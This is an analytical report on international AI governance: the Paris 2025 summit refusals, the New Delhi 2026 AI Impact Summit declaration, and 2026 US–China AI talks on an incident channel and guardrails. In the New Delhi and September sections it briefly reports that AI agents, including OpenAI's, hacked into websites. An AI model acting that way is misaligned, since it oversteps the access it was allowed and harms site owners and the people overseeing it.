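A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and failed to address harder questions about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street denied following Washington and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

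Members of the House of Lords kept asking for specifics. On 29 April Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted removed, and the minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with the precise details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July another minister answered a similar question from Lord Effingham with a letter that repeated the February explanation almost word for word and identified no passage that Britain had tried to change (Twycross, 2025).

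The security objection is still plausible, since the Paris statement dropped Bletchley's concern with cybersecurity and biotechnology. But a government that wanted more on security could have signed and published its reservations, as Italy did over one initiative when the EU approved the text. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement with which the British government disagreed. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, John Tasioulas, a philosopher there, described the refusal as partly a strategic alignment with the United States. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had argued in Transformer that the United States should not sign if the final text resembled the leaked draft, and that Britain should then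 strongly consider refusing too. These comments do not prove that Britain followed the United States, but the government's vague explanation did little to dispel the suspicion.

### A failure of preparation or a change of president

One explanation of the refusals, which the timetable supports, is that France did not secure the main participants' agreement to the text before the summit opened. EU governments were voting on a "final version" on 6 February, and four days later Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reported that the United States was unlikely to sign "based on the current draft". On the last day, a spokesman for the British prime minister said discussions were continuing. At Bletchley, by contrast, the delegations had agreed on the text before the first session.

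The other explanation is that the change of administration left the United States unable to sign any text. France had prepared the statement with input from President Biden's officials, who lost office three weeks before the summit. The new administration was still asking the public for ideas on a national AI strategy. Preparation on the Chinese side had begun in May 2024 with a government that was still in power, whereas much of the work with Washington had lost its value by 20 January.

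Taken literally, the second explanation is wrong, because the same administration signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. That does not show that it would have signed a different text in February 2025, when it had only just taken office. The American comments on the drafts between 20 January and 10 February would help to decide between the two explanations. If Washington proposed wording that France rejected, France chose its text over an American signature. If Washington refused to discuss wording, or turned down a version without the disputed passages, better preparation could not have helped. The conditions reported by The Times favour the first explanation, since they imply that Washington would have accepted some text. However, a government can also set conditions that it expects the host to refuse.

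The date of Britain's first objection would be important evidence of why it refused to sign. Britain said it had worked with the French throughout. If British officials asked for more on security in December or early January, France knew of the problem and did not resolve it. If they first objected after Trump's inauguration, that would suggest Britain was following the United States.

On the public record, the most likely explanation is that the new administration made a US signature much harder to obtain, and France then kept a text that it had good reason to think Washington would refuse. France could instead have issued the broad statement in its own name and sought signatures for a shorter one. Removing the passages on the environment and the UN to satisfy Washington would also have had drawbacks, because they mattered to many of the governments that did sign.

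### What smaller states obtained

Seven African countries (Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) signed in Paris, compared with three at Bletchley. Four Latin American countries signed, up from two. No Caribbean or Pacific island state is on the list of signatories.

The most concrete gain was a platform for public interest AI, meaning shared data, open tools, computing power and training that serve the public, not only paying customers. Its nine founding members were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Current AI, a partnership with similar aims and nearly the same government backers, started with $400 million from the French government, Google, Salesforce, several foundations and others. That sum was larger than the one announced for Africa around Bletchley, but it was for use worldwide. Italy approved the EU's endorsement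 but put off deciding whether to join the platform because too little information about it was available.

The signatories also promised to help developing countries build AI capacity and reaffirmed their support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. The UN dialogue may have mattered more to a small state than the language on access, because taking part would not depend on an invitation from the next summit's host. The International Energy Agency agreed to set up an observatory on AI's energy use. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also reported a coalition of leading companies for sustainable AI.

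None of this gave smaller states a say over frontier models. Kenya was the only African member of the network of safety institutes, and the Paris statement left out the network's work.

### The critics and the organisers

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the summit had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority. He added that there was also little discussion of present harms, which weakens the defence that France had simply shifted attention from distant dangers to immediate ones. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* described the event as a showcase for French technology companies. Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in France, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion fund. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the statement's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence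 of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

Organisations with other concerns also found the text weak. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the statement's mention of information integrity but found no concrete measures to protect it. The wider agenda meant that the statement mentioned more groups' concerns, but it committed to little on any of them.

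The organisers replied that the earlier summits had worried about the wrong things. Bouverot dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them. The organisers made a better case in the press kit, where they wrote that people around the world had told them they did not want to be passive consumers of AI and wished to help design and govern it. Some outsiders agreed. Tasioulas welcomed the shift from existential threats to human rights, inclusion and work, and an article from eTrade for all called the summit a success that had rebalanced the debate about risk.

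Participation is a good reason to add subjects, but it does not explain why France put the safety report in a back room. Bouverot should have addressed that report when she claimed there was no evidence, since it was commissioned to assess this question.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that India should not try to combine Bletchley's aims with inclusion and economic growth at the next summit, because he feared this would produce a weak text on every subject. He proposed separate talks on the security of the most advanced models, starting with Britain and the United States and later including their allies. Meanwhile, states on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, would look for common ground between the two. He thought Washington would accept a narrow agenda more readily because it would not require regulation across the whole economy. Most of the countries that signed in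 Paris would have no seat in the security talks, at least at first.

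## New Delhi 2026: more than 90 signatories and a developing-country agenda

After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised India not to combine safety, inclusion and economic growth in one summit, but India did. The AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026 and was the first in the series hosted by a developing country. The government admitted the public as well as the delegations, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) put the attendance at 300,000. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, described the public access as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit.

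### Three aims and seven working groups

Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, who had co-chaired the governance group in Paris, named three aims in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published the week before the summit. The first was for countries to discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation. The second was to present India as "the service provider for AI for the whole world", a national sales pitch much like France's a year earlier. The third was to widen access to computing power, datasets and algorithms, particularly for developing countries. This last aim reflects the choice of host most clearly, because a country with no frontier models to test is more likely to worry about getting the technology at all.

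The official themes were people, planet and progress, under which the organisers set up seven working groups called chakras. India chaired every group alongside co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. Brazil and Japan co-chaired the group on safe and trusted AI. The declaration has a section on each group's subject, in which the signatories acknowledge one or more products.

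| Working group | Products acknowledged in the declaration |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI |
| Safe and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks; a guidance note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
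| Inclusion for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling; a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles; a playbook on AI infrastructure |

The signatories "take note" of most of these products and "recognize" the others. Neither verb obliges a government to join or fund any of them.

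Besides the commons, the safety group had planned a "global governance framework for AI". The declaration contains no such framework, and if any of it survived, it was in the guidance note. Two of the groups' titles also changed in the declaration, from "Safe and trusted AI" to "Secure and Trusted AI" and from "inclusion for social empowerment" to "Access for Social Empowerment". The US administration disliked talk of both safety and inclusion, which suggests but does not prove that it asked for the changes.

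### A finished text in search of signatures

The substance of the declaration was settled at least nine days before the leaders met. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a paper dated 10 February, contains a revised draft that matches the final text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), apart from small corrections of language and a blank space for the signatories. The draft already describes the participants as having "gathered in New Delhi on 19 February 2026". On 13 February EU governments received the same text for approval, in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). Nothing of substance changed after the EU approved it, unlike in Paris, where a sentence changed after EU approval.

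India therefore delayed the declaration by a day to gather more signatures; no disputed wording remained. eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) reported that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped to pass 80 signatories. He compared his running total with the roughly 60 signatories of the Paris statement, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026).

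India released the declaration on 21 February with the support of 86 countries and two international organisations, the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund, IFAD. The declaration then worked much like an open call, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports these additions and gives a total of 91 "nations", which includes the two organisations. Colombia is missing from an earlier official list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) but appears in the ministry's later list of 90 states.

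The New Delhi list includes Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel. Of the six Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list, only Türkiye is also missing from this one. Nigeria, which endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts, is absent too.

Indian officials stressed that the frameworks were voluntary and expected this to draw in more countries, especially developing economies, according to NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision*. They were probably right, but it also makes the number of signatures a poor measure of agreement, because even governments at war with each other can sign a text that imposes no obligations on them.

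### How the wording differs from Paris

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier safety summits | Signatories commend Bletchley and Seoul | No mention |
| Risks | AI's risks to the integrity of information | "Potential security aspects"; the word "risk" never appears |
| Sovereignty and the UN | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty"; no mention of the UN |
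| Voluntariness | The word describes promises made at Bletchley and Seoul | The word appears ten times, mostly attached to the groups' products |
| Environment | AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"; an energy observatory | Energy-efficient AI systems |
| Market power | A call to avoid market concentration | No mention |

The Paris statement had already cut safety to one short paragraph. The New Delhi declaration kept a paragraph of similar scope but devoted it to security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". It is more practical than the Paris statement in one respect, because a shared collection of testing tools could help a government that has no safety institute of its own. However, it does not indicate which dangers the tools should test for.

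The declaration also does not contain the phrases "human rights" or "rule of law". Lithuania signed it, although its vice foreign minister had emphasised both at a meeting in New Delhi that week, according to its foreign ministry's *Lithuanian Delegation Participated in the "India AI Impact Summit 2026"* (2026). India's language had softened too. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had called for "governance and standards" in Paris, The Wire reported, but neither word appears in the declaration his government drafted a year later.

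Nolan (2026) also points out in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the signatories call for wider access to AI but avoid addressing the fact that a handful of countries and companies hold the computing power, data and expertise needed to build frontier models.

### Washington rejects global governance and signs

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, spoke for the United States on Friday 20 February, the day before India released the declaration. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) repeated a sentence the administration had used before: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance should answer the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He warned governments against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic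 or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He accused forums including the UN's Global Dialogue, which had not yet held its first meeting, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

He also claimed that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" isolates developing countries from the AI economy, but he named no country where this had happened. He offered American technology as the alternative. The United States would offer finance through its development and export agencies, send technical volunteers through the Peace Corps, and help partner countries' own companies fit into American export packages.

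Kratsios called this "real AI sovereignty", by which he meant owning and using the best available technology now instead of waiting to build everything at home. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, also wanted independence, but he argued that governments and hospitals need control over "the turn-on and turn-off button" because a foreign supplier could withdraw access. The declaration's clause on national sovereignty is loose enough for both men to accept.

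The US signature is easier to understand from the declaration's text than from the speech. The declaration never uses the word "governance". It also comes close to meeting the conditions that Washington reportedly set in Paris, since it mentions neither existential risk nor the UN and treats AI's environmental impact mainly as a matter of efficiency. Brookings inferred that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. This fits the evidence, though relations with the host may also have mattered. India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit, and the administration had little reason to embarrass India the same week.

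Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for refusing in Paris, because the New Delhi text contains nothing on governance and covers security only in general terms. This strengthens the suspicion that Britain was following the United States in Paris, although it may also have decided that a second refusal was not worthwhile.

China sent a vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, the same rank as its envoy to Bletchley. The summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year, and a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". On 19 February Chen presented President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative to the plenary, according to Tsinghua University's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026). Kratsios rejected global governance the next day. The United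 States and China could both sign the declaration because it takes no position on global governance, and the summit brought them no closer on the question.

### The charge that the agenda was too broad

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, told Transformer that the wider agenda might dilute what Bletchley had started. He said a good consultant would tell the organisers to push one thing, or maybe two. Singh replied that he did not know why people would say that, since the agenda was "quite wide and comprehensive", but its breadth was what Miailhe had objected to. Singh also said that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, but that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". Two years without the worst outcome are weak evidence of safety when the models keep becoming more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that same month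 that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest systems, and later in 2026 AI models hacked into websites.

Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, made a better case for widening the subject. She said that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not adequately included the expertise and circumstances of developing countries. In New Delhi she contributed a research network on AI safety for those countries. Her point justifies a different mix of people and subjects, but it does not require seven working groups.

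The summit's results were uneven against Singh's aims, with the most success on the commercial one. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over two years, and two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, announced plans of $110 billion and $100 billion over longer periods. These are pledges, and some of the money might have come without a summit. On access, the signatories took note of a voluntary charter and committed no funds.

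Singh also had the narrower goal of persuading AI companies to share data on how people use their systems, so that governments could plan retraining. Before the summit he called this a "work in progress". Leading developers and several Indian companies then signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on usage and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have tended to neglect. The summit's broad agenda evidently did not prevent the organisers from obtaining a specific promise.

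The promises are much milder than those at Seoul, where companies agreed to set limits on risk. Stuart Russell, who had condemned the Paris statement, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that people in the corridors discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this appeared in the official outcome.

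*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of the summit's initiatives were still at an early stage in mid-March. That was less than a month after the summit, too early to tell much about whether they will work. The lack of any system for tracking them is a more lasting problem. The sponsors of a voluntary platform with no deadline and no duty to report never have to explain a delay.

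The critics were right that the declaration covers its subjects thinly, but they are less convincing when they blame the number of subjects. A declaration devoted to frontier safety would also have needed an American signature to have much influence, and Kratsios had just dismissed that focus. A narrower agenda might have produced a stronger text among fewer governments, as it did in the inner group at Seoul, but probably not one that both major powers would sign.

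### Smaller states on a longer list

Twelve African states endorsed the declaration, up from seven in Paris, as did thirteen states from Latin America and the Caribbean, up from four. Trinidad and Tobago and Fiji signed, whereas no Caribbean or Pacific island state had signed in Paris a year before. The leaders of Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka attended in person. South Africa, which signed in Paris, is not on the list of signatories, and neither is Barbados, which would host a UN summit on AI safety that November.

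Choosing India as host moved the developing countries' main concern, access to AI resources, up the agenda. It comes first in the text after the preamble, and security comes third. These countries could also influence what the working groups produced through the co-chairs, although India led every group. They did not get money or guaranteed access to computing power, and the text does not give them information about the frontier models their citizens use. The United States separately offered finance tied to buying American technology.

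### Civil society and academics: present, with little say

Hickok and colleagues examined who besides governments and companies had taken part across the series. Civil society had few seats at Bletchley. France set up a steering committee and working groups with outside members, but their impact varied and access to the main summit was restricted. India went further by creating expert groups, accrediting events before the summit and putting civil society sessions on the official programme. One side event, which Hickok and colleagues helped to run, drew more than 400 people. But civil society could not attend on the day Modi addressed heads of state and senior executives.

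They call the result a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but largely exclude it from setting the agenda and taking decisions. The timetable of the declaration supports this claim. The text was final by 10 February and the summit opened on the 16th, so nothing said on panels or in most ministers' speeches could have altered it. Outsiders could only have influenced the text earlier, through the working groups or by persuading a government.

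Nadesalingam argues in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* that academics fared no better. He counted around 150 of them in New Delhi, against many hundreds of people from industry, and noted that Modi held a round table with chief executives but nothing comparable for universities. Nadesalingam is an academic himself and gives no source for his numbers, but the difference in access to the prime minister does not depend on them.

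Hickok and colleagues trace the problem to the way governments organise the series. It has no secretariat and no open method of choosing hosts, so outside groups learn late where the next summit will be and what it will discuss. Switzerland was confirmed as the next host only in New Delhi. Nobody checks whether governments and companies have kept their earlier promises, so those promises are hard to use as leverage. Hosts have no standard procedure for collecting outside proposals and adding them to a draft, so they tend to consult at the last minute. Groups from developing countries face extra barriers, and Hickok and colleagues fear that fewer of them will take part when the summit moves to Geneva.

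They mainly propose "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together instead of in parallel programmes. They also want a standard way of handling outside contributions, and cite the Internet Governance Forum, an open annual meeting under the UN, as a precedent. Such open deliberation conflicts with Velasco and colleagues' proposal to limit talks on advanced AI to a small core of states and companies.

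Tracks that mix governments with other participants could affect a declaration only if the host held them before circulating a near-final draft, which in India's case meant before early February. Even then, governments might settle the difficult passages among themselves, as they did in Paris. If the host published an early draft and explained in writing which outside proposals it had accepted or refused, the public could at least see whether that had happened.

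## The US–China talks of 2026: Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and it made little progress. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips. A few weeks before the talks, CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, had expected China to complain about export controls and the United States to raise human rights abuses, and had advised both to move on quickly to subjects on which their interests coincided. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a firmer result that November, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

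### Beijing, May: an agreement to talk

President Trump went to Beijing in mid-May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade negotiations, prepared the leaders' meetings that year, so AI reached the leaders through officials whose main business was tariffs. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), CSIS expected the visit to be the first of four meetings that year and thought Beijing wanted to forestall new US tariffs and export controls.

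Just before the visit, the news site Semafor reported that analysts thought China was unlikely to agree to significant guardrails on AI. It also cited a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused the previous month to give Beijing access to a new model that the company considered too risky to release.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the fact sheet with the Chinese account, concluded that the two governments meant different things by stability, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

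The outcome on AI was also vague. On 19 May, after Trump had left, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that the announcement gave no details of scope or content. Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the talks would look for best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. Before the visit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had suggested something broader, urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

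Bessent's subject is easier because both governments want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. Xie's subject could extend to how American and Chinese companies develop models, and neither government has shown much interest in letting the other examine that.

The governments signed nothing on AI in Beijing, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Her title is a little harsh, since they had agreed to hold a dialogue, but they had not yet decided what it would cover.

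On 21 July Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said they would be the first AI talks between the two governments since Trump returned to office. It is unclear whether officials held a separate meeting on AI before the visit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) mentions only that the economic and trade teams met in New York. Both governments later called the November talks the "next exchange", which implies an earlier one, but that may have been the leaders' own conversation.

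According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. But Trump had already agreed to a dialogue in May, so the partnerships cannot explain his original decision.

### Advice from former negotiators

Shortly before the September summit, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a study of what the dialogue could achieve. Its author, Kimmel, is a former US diplomat who did the research as a fellow at GovAI. He asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that an official dialogue would make meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI). The first group had taken part in official US–China dialogues under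 Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The second was working on AI safety in Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts from different countries. The ratings are the informed opinions of people Kimmel chose for their experience, and they do not show what either government would accept.

The former negotiators had reason to be cautious, because earlier dialogues had failed in several ways. Some stopped because of a political crisis over another issue. For example, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

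Some channels existed but did not work when officials needed them. In 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks a hotline for AI incidents could go unused in the same way.

Other agreements were impossible to enforce. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking if it was intended to give companies a competitive advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last long.

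Only two of the twelve topics scored above 50 per cent for feasibility among the former negotiators. These were nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II experts were more optimistic about nearly every topic and also considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics led:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
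- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The first three did not pass 50 per cent with the former negotiators, so they were included either because they are important or because the Track II group was optimistic about them. Kimmel argues that experts can discuss them in technical terms and that the two governments' interests broadly align. This is close to what Bessent had proposed in May. They are a reasonable place to start, but the former negotiators, who have the most experience of official talks, did not think success was likely.

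Kimmel recommends preparing a working group on one or two narrow subjects, which would begin by sharing information that can be revealed at little risk. Before the talks, Washington should ask companies, scientists and research organisations for written comments, as it did for the new US–China Board of Trade after the May summit. He suggests asking them, among other things, which safety efforts would be less successful without the other government. He would keep export controls in the economic talks, where officials already discuss them. He wanted the leaders to state publicly that catastrophic risks from AI require talks between the two countries, and ideally to show that their officials had followed up on the May announcement.

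Kimmel also addresses objections from those who distrust China. They argue that Beijing gives up little in direct talks and benefits from prolonging them, and that Chinese officials may use words such as "secure" and "controllable" to mean protection from foreign threats. He accepts much of this and adds that both governments may want to talk without acting, for instance to appear responsible or to delay binding rules. He still thinks talks are worthwhile on dangers that both countries face.

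Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies a more practical obstacle, which is that neither government has an arrangement that combines the ability to test models, authority over national security and diplomatic coordination. Better political relations alone would not prevent a repeat of Geneva, where one side sent engineers and the other sent diplomats.

### Washington, September: two accounts of one agreement

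Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", which he said was "China's position also", according to the Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In his meeting with Trump, he also asked that the countries draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026), which cited Chinese state media.

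Each government published its own account of the results. The table compares the American fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the official list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
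| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not among the eight points |

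The sentence on the dialogue's purpose is almost identical in both accounts, which suggests that officials agreed on the wording and each side then inserted its own name for the technology.

Trump had been promoting the name "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. After the talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm this. It said that China "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and kept using "artificial intelligence" itself. A joint communiqué would have required the two governments to agree on a name or leave the technology unnamed. Because they gave separate accounts, Trump could claim agreement and China did not have to contradict him.

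The difference could matter if the dialogue ever produces a joint text. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, which does not yet exist, but Trump uses the term for AI in general. A rule on "SI incidents" could therefore be read as covering chatbot failures or as applying only to a hypothetical system.

The incident channel was the most practical result, but both governments left its details open. The case for it is strong, because OpenAI had acknowledged that its AI agents, which carry out tasks online without step-by-step instructions, had hacked into websites. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way if such agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure. It also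 quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who said the real questions were what counts as an "incident" and "who sits at each end". Neither government's account answers them. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, so an officer who suspected an AI-driven attack might have two channels available and no rule for which to use.

The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." That position is compatible with a channel for reporting accidents, but would be harder to reconcile with a dialogue in which each side explains how it tests its best models.

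In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but that their belief in AI's competitive value made aggressive joint action very difficult. The results support her view. They also fell short of what Kimmel had hoped to hear from the leaders. The governments mentioned "risks and benefits" without saying that any of the risks were catastrophic.

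### Shenzhen, November: guardrails without definitions

In early November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". This was more ambitious than the aim he had described in May. Britain had discussed testing before release with its allies on the second day at Bletchley, in a group that did not include China.

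Trump and Xi met on Thursday 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The timing was awkward. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, after admitting to an affair with a woman who may be a Chinese spy. On Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent.

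Trump said afterwards that he and Xi thought safeguards, at least minimal ones, were a good thing. When asked what minimal safeguards would mean, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Back in Washington the next day, he announced, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further information on what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

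The announcement was still a change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. It conflicts less with Michael Kratsios's speech in New Delhi than it first appears to, because Kratsios had rejected *global* governance of AI, and guardrails agreed between two governments need no international body.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported a more definite result. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in the same interview Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Under the first version, a human would have to help choose every drone target, while under the second,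 a commander might only need to approve the operation as a whole. AsiaOne cites no Chinese confirmation, and Trump's admission about definitions makes it doubtful that the leaders had settled the point.

### What was in place by late November

| Result | Announcement | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue between the governments | China in May; both governments in September | The leaders had discussed AI in Shenzhen; unclear whether officials held a separate session |
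| Incident channel | Both governments in September | No announcement that it had opened |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent on 20 November | His spoken account, with no published text |
| Joint guardrails | Trump on 20 November | No content or timetable |

On this evidence, the dialogue had begun, at least between the leaders, but nothing else was in operation. In September the governments had only agreed to set up an "AI hotline", though some press reports describe it as if it already existed. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times expected the leaders to bring the hotline closer to completion, but neither Trump nor Bessent claimed afterwards that they had. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff reductions and the future of their trade truce.

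Two months is a short time for rival governments to build a secure channel, so the delay does not show bad faith. The greater worry is that the leaders moved on to guardrails before their governments had publicly settled what counts as an incident.

### Conditions for the talks

Neither government's September statement on AI sets a condition for taking part. Commentators have inferred most of what they call preconditions from how the two sides behaved, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

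According to Carnegie, the Chinese delegation in 2024 wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Carnegie also discusses a possible "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax the controls in exchange for stronger Chinese commitments on AI safety. There is no official sign that Beijing asked for either in 2026. The US trade representative said after the May summit that the leaders had not discussed chip controls, and China's September list does not mention them.

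The chip trade also suggests that China was not seeking access to the chips already on offer in return for its cooperation. Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip though not its best. Stan reported in September that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips, and Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders". Beijing might still want better chips. It went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after Washington had tightened the controls, so lifting them was evidently not a condition for attending, though it could still be a condition for agreeing to anything specific.

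Kimmel's advice to keep export controls in the economic talks is sensible, but the same two officials prepared the leaders' meetings and led the trade negotiations, so they could hardly keep the two subjects separate.

Trump pressed for his preferred term for AI but did not make its use a condition for the talks. China kept using "AI", and the talks went ahead.

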